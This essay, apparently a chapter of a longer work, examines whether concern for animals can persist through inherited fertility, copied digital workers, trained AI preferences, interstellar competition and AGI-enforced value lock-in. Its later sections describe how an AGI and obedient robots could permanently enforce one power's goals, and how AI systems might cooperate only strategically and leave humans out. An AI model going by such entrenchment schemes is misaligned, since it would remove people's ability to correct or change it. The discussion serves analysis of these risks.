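Suppose women have two children on average and family sizes vary at random, following a Poisson distribution. The average child then grows up in a family with three children, because a family with six children is counted six times in that average and a childless couple is not counted at all. The next generation of parents therefore comes from families with one more child than average. If they inherit 30% of that difference, fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman in each generation.

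When Collins and Page added the heritability of fertility to the United Nations' forecasting method, projected world fertility at the end of the century rose from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and projected world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. The UN has since lowered its forecast, so the effect would have to overcome a stronger decline than they assumed. They acknowledge that cultural change could speed up or slow the rise in fertility.

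Critics of such forecasts point out that inheriting high fertility isn't enough for lasting growth. Suppose women of a high-fertility type have 1.25 daughters each and all other women have 0.5. Three-quarters of the first group's daughters take after their mothers, as do 80% of the second group's, and the rest switch. High-fertility women then have more than enough daughters to replace themselves, but so many of those daughters choose small families that the population shrinks by about 1% per generation, even though daughters tend to resemble their mothers.

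That is a strong objection to predicting endless population growth, but a weaker one to predicting that the high-fertility type will dominate, since in this example it settles at about two-thirds of the shrinking population. The forecast could also fail more simply, if even the most fertile groups come to want fewer than two children.

### Whether children inherit concern for animals

There is little evidence on how many children of vegetarians are still vegetarian as adults, and even less on whether people inherit a more general concern for animals. The University of Exeter's *Children and teenagers more open to meat free diets* describes a study in which most young people who gave up meat eventually went back to it. Support from their parents was the strongest factor in whether they kept to the diet, but parents were often more supportive when their children returned to meat. A vegetarian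 household removes some practical obstacles, such as having to fit in with family meals. This suggests that vegetarians' children are more likely than other children to be vegetarian, but we can't infer from this how much more likely.

The share of vegetarians in America has hardly changed since 1999, so births don't seem to give them much of an advantage. Suppose vegetarians have as many children as other people, and half of those children eat meat as adults. To keep vegetarians at 5% of the population, about 2.6% of everyone else's children would have to become vegetarian. Half of each new generation of vegetarians would then come from families that eat meat.

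A preference can therefore persist even if the people who hold it have few children. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it can last indefinitely. In *On Evolved Values* he imagines someone whose actions are making the colour purple more common. If the habits that lead people to promote purple also leave them with fewer descendants than their rivals, he expects purple to decline eventually. Concern for animals could decline in the same way if its advocates spend money on campaigns that they might otherwise have spent on raising a third child.

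Whether Hanson is right depends on how many people remain open to persuasion. As long as most people are open to new ideas, advocates can maintain their numbers by recruiting people raised in other families, as secular French people have done. But if insular groups keep growing and retain nearly all their children, the people whom outsiders can persuade will become a smaller share of the population. Advocates would then need to persuade members of the insular groups, which might be very difficult.

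A group with high birth rates also spreads its other preferences. Concern for animals would spread well among people who already raise large families in close communities, where shared meals and schools could support it. Seventh-day Adventists, for instance, recommend a vegetarian diet to their members, though health is an important reason. A group's growth changes votes only on issues where the group differs from its neighbours. Juniewicz notes that Haredim differ sharply from other Israeli Jews over religion's role in public life but much less over several other political questions. Births could therefore make a country much more religious without changing how it treats animals.

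### Hanson's world of copied workers

Digital minds could multiply far faster than humans. A child takes about 20 years to grow up and may reject her parents' preferences, whereas a copy of an adult digital mind is an adult from the start and begins with all of the original's preferences (a later section considers how long they stay the same). If the copies of one mind doubled in number every month, there would be more than a billion of them after two and a half years. At one doubling per 30-year generation, this would take 900 years.

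In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson considers what might happen if people learned to scan human brains and emulate them on computers before they could build other kinds of AI. An employer could then hire a thousand copies of the best engineer instead of a thousand different engineers. Since copying a worker takes little more than extra hardware, competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an emulation. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of just a few hundred or a few thousand people.

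Employers would pick these people for their productivity, but every copy would also have the original's religion, tastes and feelings about animals. If the most widely copied engineer happened to love horses, billions of workers would too. A preference that few people hold today could become common because one of the chosen people holds it, and one that millions hold could disappear.

Suppose 1% of people are devoted to animals, and employers choose 300 people to copy whose views on animals are effectively a random sample of the population's. On average three will be devoted to animals, but there is a 5% chance that none will be. Even if exactly three are, their share of the new population depends on how often employers copy them. If one is an outstanding surgeon whose copies make up a tenth of all emulations, at least 10% of emulations will begin with her devotion to animals. If all three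 are mediocre compared with the other 297, their copies could make up far less than 1% of emulations.

Real employers would favour people who are willing to work very long hours and to have themselves copied, rather than typical people. Nobody knows whether such people care more or less about animals than others do. But even a small correlation between this willingness and concern for animals could matter a lot, because employers would be choosing the people who are most willing.

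Even in large numbers, these workers would each have little wealth. Suppose a worker has a slight concern for animals that would affect her spending only if she were 1,000 times richer. If her wages just cover her hardware, she will never act on that concern on her own. The modest preferences of a trillion such workers might therefore have no effect on what they buy. The wealth would go to the owners of the hardware and other capital, who might be few and have quite different views.

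Copies might find it easier than the 990 to pay for things together without free riding. A thousand recent copies of one woman think alike, and each knows that the others are probably reaching the same decision for the same reasons. If the woman is someone who contributes when she expects others to do the same, nearly all the copies will contribute. This helps only if they earn more than it costs to run them, because otherwise they have nothing to contribute.

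### Votes for minds that can be copied

If copies could vote, even poor ones would have influence. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it is hard to give digital minds equal votes while letting people copy them freely. In the society of 1,000, the ten devoted people could make 981 copies of themselves and outvote the other 990 on every question without persuading anyone. They could do this between the announcement of an election and polling day.

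The 990 would presumably respond by making copies too. If everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth on new voters, the ten would end up with 1% of the votes, because they own 1% of the wealth. Election results would then depend on how much hardware each side could afford, so a rich minority could outvote a poor majority, and equal votes would no longer protect people who have little else.

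One possible rule is to give copies no vote. The ten would then keep their ten votes, however many copies they made. Like animals, the copies would depend on what voters happened to want for them, although they could tell voters when they objected.

Another rule is to divide the original's vote among her copies. If one of the ten made 9,000 copies, she and her copies would share one vote, and the ten would still control 1% of the total. This removes the incentive to make copies to win elections. The rule is harder to defend if the copies lead separate lives. After 20 years they might have different friends and disagree about politics, yet 90% of all minds would share a thousandth of the votes.

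The rule also requires someone to decide what counts as a copy. The ten could edit each new mind a little, or train minds from scratch that shared their views on animals. To prevent this, a society would have to limit the creation of all new voters, perhaps by allowing each citizen to create two in a lifetime. Copying would then change the electorate about as slowly as births do. A waiting period would be weaker, because a patient group could make its copies now and win the election in 18 years.

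Each of these rules favours preferences that are common when it comes into force. Dividing votes among copies, for example, preserves the balance between families of minds that existed when copying began. That would protect a majority that cares slightly about animals from a small group that wants to farm them on a huge scale, but it would also protect a majority that doesn't care about animals from the ten.

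### Preferences that developers choose

Companies that train AI systems can shape a workforce's preferences more directly than Hanson's employers could. Hanson's employers would have to find a productive person who cares about animals, whereas an AI company can try to train that concern into a model and then run as many copies as customers will pay for. Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expect that, if such systems are ever conscious, companies will produce more of them in the first decade than governments or universities will. They also expect production to be concentrated in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China. A handful of developers could therefore determine what most of the working population wants.

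Some developers publish the principles they train towards. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally in a long list of things for Claude to weigh, but doesn't give that welfare a fixed weight against other considerations, such as a customer's wish to save money. OpenAI's Model Spec serves the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, a goal that doesn't mention animals. A model that pursued this goal could still protect animals for the sake of people who care about them, but its concern for animals would then depend on how much those people cared.

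A published principle also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Most current models call animal welfare an important concern when evaluators ask them directly. They differ more in how often they notice that an ordinary request affects animals, such as a request for help buying food for a canteen. They differ most in whether they stick to their concern when it conflicts with something else or when the user objects.

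As with the British survey on farmed animals, agreement that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of behavior when a sacrifice is required. A model's concern may also be less a general preference than a habit that some wordings trigger and others don't. Two copies of the same model could then treat the same hens differently because their users phrased a request differently.

Developers can't yet set the strength of a model's concern precisely. They can tell a model that animals matter, or reward it for good answers in thousands of practical cases, but neither method lets them choose a weight of 1/1,000 rather than 1/100. The earlier examples of satiation and joint payment show that this difference can determine whether a weak preference has any effect.

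Copies of one model would also make more uniform mistakes than people do. Of 1,000 human farm inspectors, about ten might be devoted to animals, and they might report cruelty that the others overlook. If the inspectors are 1,000 copies of one model, nearly all of them will either notice a certain kind of cruelty, such as cruelty to shrimps, or miss it.

### Influence without property or votes

AI workers that own nothing and can't vote can still have influence because, unlike hens, they make decisions on people's behalf. Suppose an AI system buys groceries for 400 of the 1,000 people in the model society, and half of those 400 have never told it what kind of eggs they want. If it chooses cage-free eggs for those 200 people, it decides 20% of the society's egg purchases, which is 20 times the share that the ten devoted people decide through their own shopping.

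The system's influence depends on what its owners and users allow. The 200 people are paying about a dollar more per dozen eggs, and some of them will notice. They can tell the system to buy the cheaper eggs or switch to one that does so without being told. The developer can also retrain the model and change the preferences of the whole workforce at once, which no employer of human beings can do.

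A system's concern for animals will therefore probably have the most effect where users care little about which option it chooses. Wealth would make such cases more common, because a dollar matters less to a richer shopper. Delegation would too, because people who leave thousands of small decisions to an AI can't check them all. If the 990 care slightly about hens but never get around to acting on it, a system that acts on that concern by default might serve their preferences better than their own shopping does.

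Copies might also demand property or votes for themselves. Caviola and Saad's respondents mostly expected that many digital minds would consistently claim to deserve legal protection or further civil rights. They were divided on whether these rights would become a major political issue within a decade of the first digital mind. If such minds won the vote, the preferences developers had given them would start to decide elections. A developer that wanted to influence those elections would have a reason to choose the preferences accordingly, before anyone had agreed on how to count copies.

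## Whether competition removes preferences that cost something

Parents, savers and AI developers can influence what the next generation of people or machines wants, but a preference that slows its holders' growth may not last. In 2004 Nick Bostrom considered futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. If some groups invest everything in growth while others spend part of their resources on music, holidays or the welfare of hens, the first groups will eventually own nearly everything. The patient savers described in an earlier section also benefit from this process until they start spending.

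### What a small handicap does over time

Suppose a preference lowers its holders' growth rate by c a year compared with everyone else's. After T years, the handicap has multiplied their odds (the ratio of their share to everyone else's) by

e^(−cT).

A handicap of 0.1% a year leaves a group with 37% of its original odds after 1,000 years and about 1/22,000 of them after 10,000 years. The table applies this handicap to a small group and a large one.

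| Years | Group that starts at 1% | Group that starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 4,600 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005% | 0.4% |

Even a preference that nearly everyone holds can disappear this way, if the few people who lack it grow slightly faster.

But some expenses don't slow a group's growth. If the ten devoted people pay for better henhouses with money their neighbours would spend on holidays, both groups grow equally fast and c is zero. A one-time expense also does little harm, because giving up 1% of everything once multiplies the odds by about 0.99 and doesn't lower them any further.

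### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how such competition might affect settlers spreading through space. In his model, a ship lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds a colony there and launches more ships. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. Colonies differ in what they want, and settlement has gone on long enough that the fastest settlers are in front.

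If each colony at the front produced two surviving daughter colonies, some colonies could launch fewer but faster ships and pull ahead without dying out. Some colonies at the new front could then do the same, and this continues until no surplus is left to trade for speed. Each colony then launches a great many ships, of which only one survives on average. A colony that spends 1% of its resources on anything besides ships leaves about 0.99 successors instead of one. If its descendants do the same, their expected number at the front after 1,000 generations is about 0.00004.

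Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry have no use for resources that can't support rapid growth, which may include most of a star's light. A slower wave of settlers with other preferences could use what the first wave left behind, so the first settlers may not be the ones who use most of the matter. Hanson says he has not considered such waves in much depth, but he notes that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first one's speed would reach less than half the volume.

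The result also depends on settlement taking many generations. *Space races* points out that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so selection has many chances to act, whereas long-range settlement takes only a few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then send copies of itself to every star in its galaxy. If settlement took ten generations instead of 1,000, a colony that spent 1% on something else each generation would still have 90% of the descendants it could have had. However, this plan is not designed for speed, so rivals in a race might choose a different one.

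### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Carl Shulman gave a more general reply to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and produce much less or even negative welfare.

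Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn their resources into happy lives.

Until then, the Eudaimonians only have to carry an instruction to create good lives later, or simply to obey messages that arrive later. A probe needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data, and the instruction might add a billionth to that. The probe's engines, shielding and factories could weigh far more than its memory, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorites and the uneven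 spacing of stars would make a much larger difference.

Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light years, and this handicap of one in a trillion is far too small to matter over that distance. In endless space it would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

The Eudaimonians would waste some resources. They would dismantle one solar system if that helped them reach many others, because they could then create more happy lives overall. But extra speed would be worth less to them as the reachable universe filled up, so they would stop wasting resources well before the end. Locusts behind the frontier would continue, perhaps taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up.

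Hanson replied that a group with a large part of the original frontier could keep a large part of the unburned resources, but that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe differs from finding a human with that much patience. The first probes' designers would still have to agree to include it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), which kinds of settlers prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

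Shulman's reply seems right about the kind of preference he chose, but it doesn't imply that anyone would end up with a larger share than they start with. If the ten devoted people control 1% of the ships, they can expect about 1% of the galaxies. They might still produce most of the good experience in the universe if they use their resources far more efficiently than everyone else.

### Goals that can wait and constraints that cannot

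The Eudaimonians can wait because they value a happy life in 10 billion years as much as one today. People who refuse to cause suffering can't postpone acting on that preference, because refusing later wouldn't make up for suffering they had already caused. If the fastest way to build probes uses minds that suffer, people who refuse to use them need a slower method from the start.

The same distinction applies outside space travel. Someone who wants to build an animal sanctuary can invest first and build later, while someone who won't own shares in factory farms has to accept whatever return the other shares pay.

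How much a group loses when its scruples slow its growth depends on how much growth is still to come. Growing by a factor of 10³⁰ takes about 100 doublings. In that time, a group whose scruples make it 1% slower completes 99 doublings and ends up with half as much as it would have had. If its scruples make it 10% slower, it completes 90 doublings and ends up with about a thousandth. A limit on total growth therefore protects a group only if its scruples slow it slightly.

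Some people who care about suffering could escape the constraint. A person who wants as little suffering as possible over all time might accept the suffering of a million workers now if their work gave her control of a galaxy in which a trillion minds would otherwise suffer. She could then postpone acting on her concern. But many people who object to cruelty would refuse to take part in it even then, and the workers would also have good reason to object.

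### Whether selection favours people who don't mind suffering

Jim Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilisations or AIs with the most territory will tend to have those values. This selection can happen between civilisations or among the groups within one. Buhler expects selection within civilisations to matter much more, unless a civilisation fixes its values early. He thinks Shulman's argument may greatly weaken the selection effect for some values, but in a follow-up essay he argues that concern about suffering is particularly vulnerable to it.

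He compares two groups that both value pleasure, only one of which minds suffering. If they expanded without caution, they would cause suffering in proportion to the value they created. The indifferent group ignores this suffering, while the concerned group has to spend time and resources reducing it and may wonder whether to expand at all.

Buhler gives several reasons why the concerned group can't just expand first and deal with suffering later. Programs that suffer might be useful during the expansion. The group also has to think about conflicts with other civilisations before it meets them. Distorted values are a greater risk for this group too, since a project to create happy minds could end up creating miserable ones. He expects that members who joined the indifferent group to argue for caution would slow its project and gradually lose influence over it.

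Buhler seems right about the direction of the effect, because most of his examples are constraints that apply from the start. He is much less sure about its size. One reader pointed out that selection needs many different competitors over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence each time. The people now competing to control advanced AI seem more acquisitive than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the process will hardly begin until people race to settle space. Another reader thought ships might easily get close to the speed of light, so slightly expansionist civilisations would spread about as fast as extremely expansionist ones.

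The most important uncertainty is whether suffering is useful. A third reader compared full technological development to a mountain summit. If many paths lead to the top, people who refuse to create suffering programs can take a different path and lose little. If the only path requires such programs, those people will fall behind or never arrive. Several paths seem more likely, since engineers can usually find more than one way to make a machine avoid damage, but this is a guess about minds nobody has built.

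A preference that takes effort or resources to satisfy can also bring advantages. One of Buhler's readers observed that religious people spend a lot of effort on religion and yet seem to have more children. Buhler answered that people in rich countries today can survive with almost any values, so selection is unusually weak. Another possible explanation is that religious demands help hold together communities that raise large families, as may be true of the Amish and the Haredim. Concern for suffering might spread if it made people more trustworthy partners, though there is little evidence that it does.

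If selection did leave only people indifferent to suffering, one benefit would be that nobody could extort resources from them by threatening to create suffering. Buhler accepted this point when a reader raised it, but added that suffering could still arise as a by-product and that fewer people would be trying to prevent it.

### Rivals who want only growth

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Two civilisations might both burn stars to get ahead, even though both would rather go slower. They could solve this with an agreement if each could trust the other to keep it.

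The second problem arises if good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" holds that they are not, because someone who wants happy minds can do everything that someone who wants paperclips does until it is time to make the minds or the paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well fail. Locusts, which want to burn resources, might destroy a galaxy to travel 1% faster, which even a paperclip-maker would consider a waste. No agreement would stop them, because the burning is itself what they want. Scruples about lying, a duty to protect frail biological humans and a habit of thinking before acting could also be disadvantages against rivals without them.

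However, Locusts would first have to arise. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems. Shulman noted that the first probes would require an enormous mobilisation of resources, and that expansion for its own sake isn't an exciting cause. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would build Locusts on purpose. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would emerge gradually, because a long race rewards anyone who starts to value power for its own sake.

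It is also unclear whether Locusts could take territory that others have already settled. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them easily, mainly because attackers would have to cross vast distances. On that view, doing nothing about Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter also mentions a counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. If defence is easy, slow growth is a disadvantage only until the empty territory runs out, because slow groups can then keep what they have.

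Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require strict limits on competition, such as a ban on creating beings with Locust-like values. He finds this frightening, because anyone with enough power to enforce the ban could also enforce tyranny or stop people from learning and experimenting. A small minority has particular reason to worry, since the authority that protected the ten from Locusts could also forbid them to build anything it considered a threat.

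A world of Locusts might have some value. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. They might also be as varied as the species in an ecosystem. But they would still fight, and he suggests that people might feel about such a world as they feel about nature today. Someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives would find little comfort in that comparison.

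### When competition rewards kindness

Some writers have expected competition to favour good values. Hanson quotes a 1983 argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that aggressive civilisations tend to destroy themselves with their weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. But if even one aggressive civilisation survived, it could settle the galaxy.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that harsh competition has to end with identical beings that care only about growth (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, December 2025). He points to plankton, which are very diverse even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. When one type becomes common, others evolve to counter it, so its advantage shrinks.

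Affection, play and anger at cheats also evolved under harsh competition, largely because creatures that cooperate can defeat those that don't. Millidge thinks AIs might develop something similar, but only if they had roughly equal power, gained from trading with one another, met repeatedly and remembered who cheated. They would also have to find it too difficult to calculate each time whether betrayal would benefit them, because otherwise they would not need general rules such as "don't steal".

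One critic replied that an AI can cooperate for purely strategic reasons. Humans often value their friends for their own sake, but such an AI would drop an ally once the alliance stopped being useful. An AI that acquired more computer chips could also run more copies of itself instead of looking for partners. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, and that it did in human evolution.

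Another critic pointed out that this goodness developed among humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. This is a serious problem for the hope that competition will protect animals, because hens, for example, have no power, nothing to trade and no way to punish a farmer who mistreats them, so they meet none of Millidge's conditions.

People feel sorry for animals, probably because other creatures trigger feelings that evolved to help us care for children and allies. There was no selection pressure to make those feelings more precise. But minds that could calculate exactly whom they would benefit from helping might never develop such feelings for the helpless.

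### Farms, wild nature and digital labour

Competition between farmers can quickly remove kinder farming. If one farmer gives her hens more space but must sell the eggs at the same price as everyone else, her rivals can expand faster and may buy her farm within a decade. A law that applies to every farmer removes this disadvantage, provided it also covers imports, as the rejected Swiss initiative would have done. Labels can also help a few farmers if some shoppers will pay for better treatment.

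A whole society that treats its animals well has much less to fear from competition. Suppose good treatment costs 0.5% of its income, capital earns 5% a year, and the society would otherwise have invested the money. Its wealth then grows 0.025 percentage points a year more slowly, and halves relative to a crueller rival's in about 2,800 years. If the society spends less on luxuries instead, it doesn't fall behind at all. The cost of feed will probably end most animal farming long before those 2,800 years have passed.

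The risk of spreading wild-animal suffering may be lowest while settlers are racing to expand. Settlers in a hurry have no reason to carry ecosystems between the stars or spend centuries giving planets breathable air, so refusing to spread wildlife would not slow them down. The risk grows after the race, when people who love nature have whole galaxies and plenty of time to create forests. They can postpone this until then, just as the Eudaimonians can postpone creating happy lives. Someone who wants to prevent large-scale wild-animal suffering therefore needs influence over what settlers do once they stop expanding.

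Helping the wild animals that already exist is more urgent. A group could, without falling behind its competitors, postpone this help until it had finished settling space, but every animal alive today would be dead by then.

Digital labour is the hardest case because workers are useful from the beginning. If minds that suffer work no better than minds that don't, a group can refuse to use them without slowing its growth. But if refusing makes its economy grow 10% more slowly, then by the time its rivals have doubled their resources 100 times, the group will have only about a thousandth of what it could have had. This would happen even if the group were patient and intended to do good in the distant future.

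The group could avoid this loss if everyone agreed to use only software that doesn't suffer. Everyone would grow more slowly, but nobody would fall behind. Tomasik suggested that people who only want more territory might accept such a rule in exchange for a larger share of the stars. They would probably ask for a smaller share before the race began, when nobody yet had a lead or an economy built on suffering workers. Locusts would never agree to slow down, even for a larger share of the stars.

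## Whether preferences and their weights persist

A group can survive every kind of competition and still lose its original preferences. A preference can matter in the distant future only if someone still holds it and its holders keep the wealth, votes or other means that give it influence.

Preferences and their weights can each last without the other. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) recounts that Mary I ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, and that Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later and executed scores of Catholics. Many English Catholics kept their faith anyway, but from 1678 to 1829 none could sit in Parliament.

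The Mormon Church outlasted its support for polygamy. As Forethought describes, polygamy was a defining feature of the church until the US government put intense pressure on it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who gave money to the church in 1850 to help polygamy spread would have strengthened a group that came to oppose it.

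The ten devoted people in the society of 1,000 need both their concern for animals and their share of resources to last. Suppose that in each century their heirs have a 90% chance of continuing to care about animals and, independently, a 90% chance of keeping their share of resources. After ten centuries, there is a 35% chance that each has lasted, but only a 12% chance that both have.

### Imperfect heirs and exact copies

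Human values drift partly because, as Christiano noted, children and new staff bring values of their own. Suppose the ten set up a foundation whose staff are all devoted to animals, but only 1% of the people it can hire are. Suppose also that careful interviewing preserves 80% of the difference between the staff and the people it can hire each time the whole staff changes. After ten such changes, only 12% of the staff would be devoted to animals. If interviewing preserved 99% of the difference, 91% of the staff would be devoted to animals after ten changes, and 37% after 100.

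Computers can copy far more accurately. Shulman pointed out that a machine can keep several copies of its instructions, compare them and repair any that differ. If each stored digit has a one in 1,000 chance of changing between checks, a majority vote among three copies gets a digit wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five gets it wrong about once in 100 million. Better error-correcting codes reach the same accuracy with less storage.

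This protects the stored instructions, but a mind that learns will change from the version its makers stored. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, its owners could protect that file and let the rest of the system learn. In today's trained networks, goals and knowledge seem to be mixed together in the same billions of numbers, and further training changes those numbers. Owners would have to stop such a system from learning, or find a way to check whether learning had changed its goals.

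Minds can also influence one another. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift at very different natural rates from ours, if they inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for people who change the culture. They would also live faster, in an economy that might double every few months, so they could drift as far in a decade as we do in centuries. This point is strong for emulated people, who would argue and follow fashions as we do, but weaker for systems designed to resist persuasion.

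Christiano's argument in his 2013 post assumed that people would soon build systems with stable values, before much more selection had taken place, and would manage to give them the altruistic values people still had. It also assumed that these systems could compete with rivals whose values drift. A reader of the post suspected that the kind of stable system humans could build in time would be too inefficient to compete, although it might survive without competitors. Many AI researchers also preferred designs made of loosely connected rules of thumb, which would be harder to keep stable.

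Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it between 50% and 90%. He conceded less about competition, because a rival that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run unless it wins some irreversible victory early, such as killing everyone else. That reply addresses short-sighted rivals, but not a rival that plans just as well and saves effort by not checking whether its successors share its aims. Such a rival could grow slightly faster, and the last section showed that a small difference in growth is enough to decide the long-run outcome.

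### How preferences could be locked in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let a group with no rivals preserve its values more or less indefinitely. They count a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. On this definition, society can keep changing after a lock-in, because only the range of likely long-run outcomes has to shrink.

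Forethought summarises their method with the example of a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever:

- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- It builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution, and to consult the AGI when the meaning is in doubt.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
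- As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

The last step is meant to solve the problem of minds that learn. Forethought compares it to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

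Several other technologies would remove the usual causes of change. Stalin died in 1953, but a digital copy of him could have stayed in power and filled the army and the Politburo with more copies. Rulers who wanted successors could design them to share their views, and a population designed to approve of its government would need little surveillance. People could also edit their own minds so that no evidence would ever change their religion or politics. Once people had discovered nearly every technology, new inventions would no longer upset the existing arrangement.

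If defence were much easier than attack, each group could keep whatever star systems it had, so the first division of space might last indefinitely without anyone controlling the world. That division might happen early. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach.

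A government could also keep power indefinitely without having a permanent method at the start. It could secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and so on, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Its chance of lasting depends on whether the risk of losing power keeps falling. A regime with a constant 10% risk each decade has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

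The obvious objection is that no empire or creed has ever made its influence permanent. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, and that death, unreliable heirs and unexpected inventions, which have so far kept history from settling, may all come to an end. This is a good reason not to assume that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't show that history will settle soon. MacAskill's own estimate is fairly moderate. He expects the variance in how well the future could go to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

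The method also has a gap on animals. The ghost of Madison could explain what he meant by a phrase, but not what he would have wanted for beings he never imagined. If today's voters locked in a law against cruelty to animals, the AGI would eventually have to decide whether a simulated hen is an animal. Perfect records of what voters thought in 2026 might not settle the question, because most voters have never thought about it.

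One of Hanson's readers argued that if it is very hard to make an AI share its maker's goals, the first superhuman AI will face the same problem whenever it tries to build a better one. It might refuse to improve itself, but then a less careful rival could overtake it. A power that controlled the whole world could forbid such rivals, but a country that controlled only part of it would have to hope that defence really is easy.

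### Why the date matters

An early lock-in would preserve roughly today's balance of influence, while a late one would preserve whatever balance persuasion, saving and births had produced by then. In the society of 1,000, the consequences for animals also depend on whether the lock-in fixes property, preferences or laws.

| What is fixed early | The ten devoted people | The 990 who care slightly |
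|---|---|---|
| Who owns what share | They stay at 1% of resources unless they can trade | They can still start giving as society grows richer |
| What people want | They can't win converts, but they can still save | Their concern stays slight, and takes effect once they are rich enough |
| How the law treats animals | They can neither buy nor campaign for a change | They can change what they buy, but not what everyone must do |

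The last of these is probably the worst for animals, because today's laws allow factory farming. Permanently fixing people's preferences would be less harmful than it sounds, because people who care only a little about animals may still act on that concern once they are rich enough.

How people divide up space also affects what an early lock-in preserves. If whoever arrives first keeps each star system, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will keep most of them. An auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. An equal split per person would give the ten people 1% of the systems whenever it took place, unless they had recruited or raised more people like themselves.

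Delay gives the ten time to save and persuade, but it gives dynasties and fanatics time too. The ten might therefore want to settle one narrow question early, such as whether to ban creating minds that suffer, and leave the rest open. Forethought warns that a commitment to a few minimal moral norms could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. The norm could also be slightly wrong. The US Constitution has helped preserve liberal values for more than two centuries, but its original text barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. An AGI that enforced that text without amendments would have left slavery legal wherever a state allowed it.

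### What reflection would do to a weak preference

People might instead delay a lock-in so that everyone could first think carefully about what they want. Most of the 990 have hardly thought about animals, and advanced AI could help them examine the arguments for as long as they liked. Christiano expected people's values not to vary too widely after reflection, but Forethought expects that they would.

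One of its reasons is that people agree today partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still near each other, whichever way they go. After 100 miles, a small difference in direction puts them far apart. If reflection is partly a random walk, with each step in an unpredictable direction, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting 100 times as long would take people about ten times as far.

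People also agree now because goods like health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of these, they have to decide what to use them for. Two people who both want as much happiness as possible might still disagree about what kinds of minds to create, and about which of their experiences are best. Forethought doubts that anything would lead such people to agree if there are no moral facts. If there are moral facts, people might find them so strange that they would rather not act on them.

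If the views of the 990 scattered, the effect would depend on how they pay for things. Suppose each of them values a unit spent on animals at 1/500 of a unit spent on herself today. If all 990 pay one unit in tax, each gets 1.98 units of value for the one she pays, so they all support the tax. Now suppose reflection makes half of them care ten times as much and the other half ten times as little. The same tax is then worth 19.8 units to each person in the first half and 0.2 to each person in the second. The second half would oppose it, and the ten devoted people would break the 495 to 495 tie.

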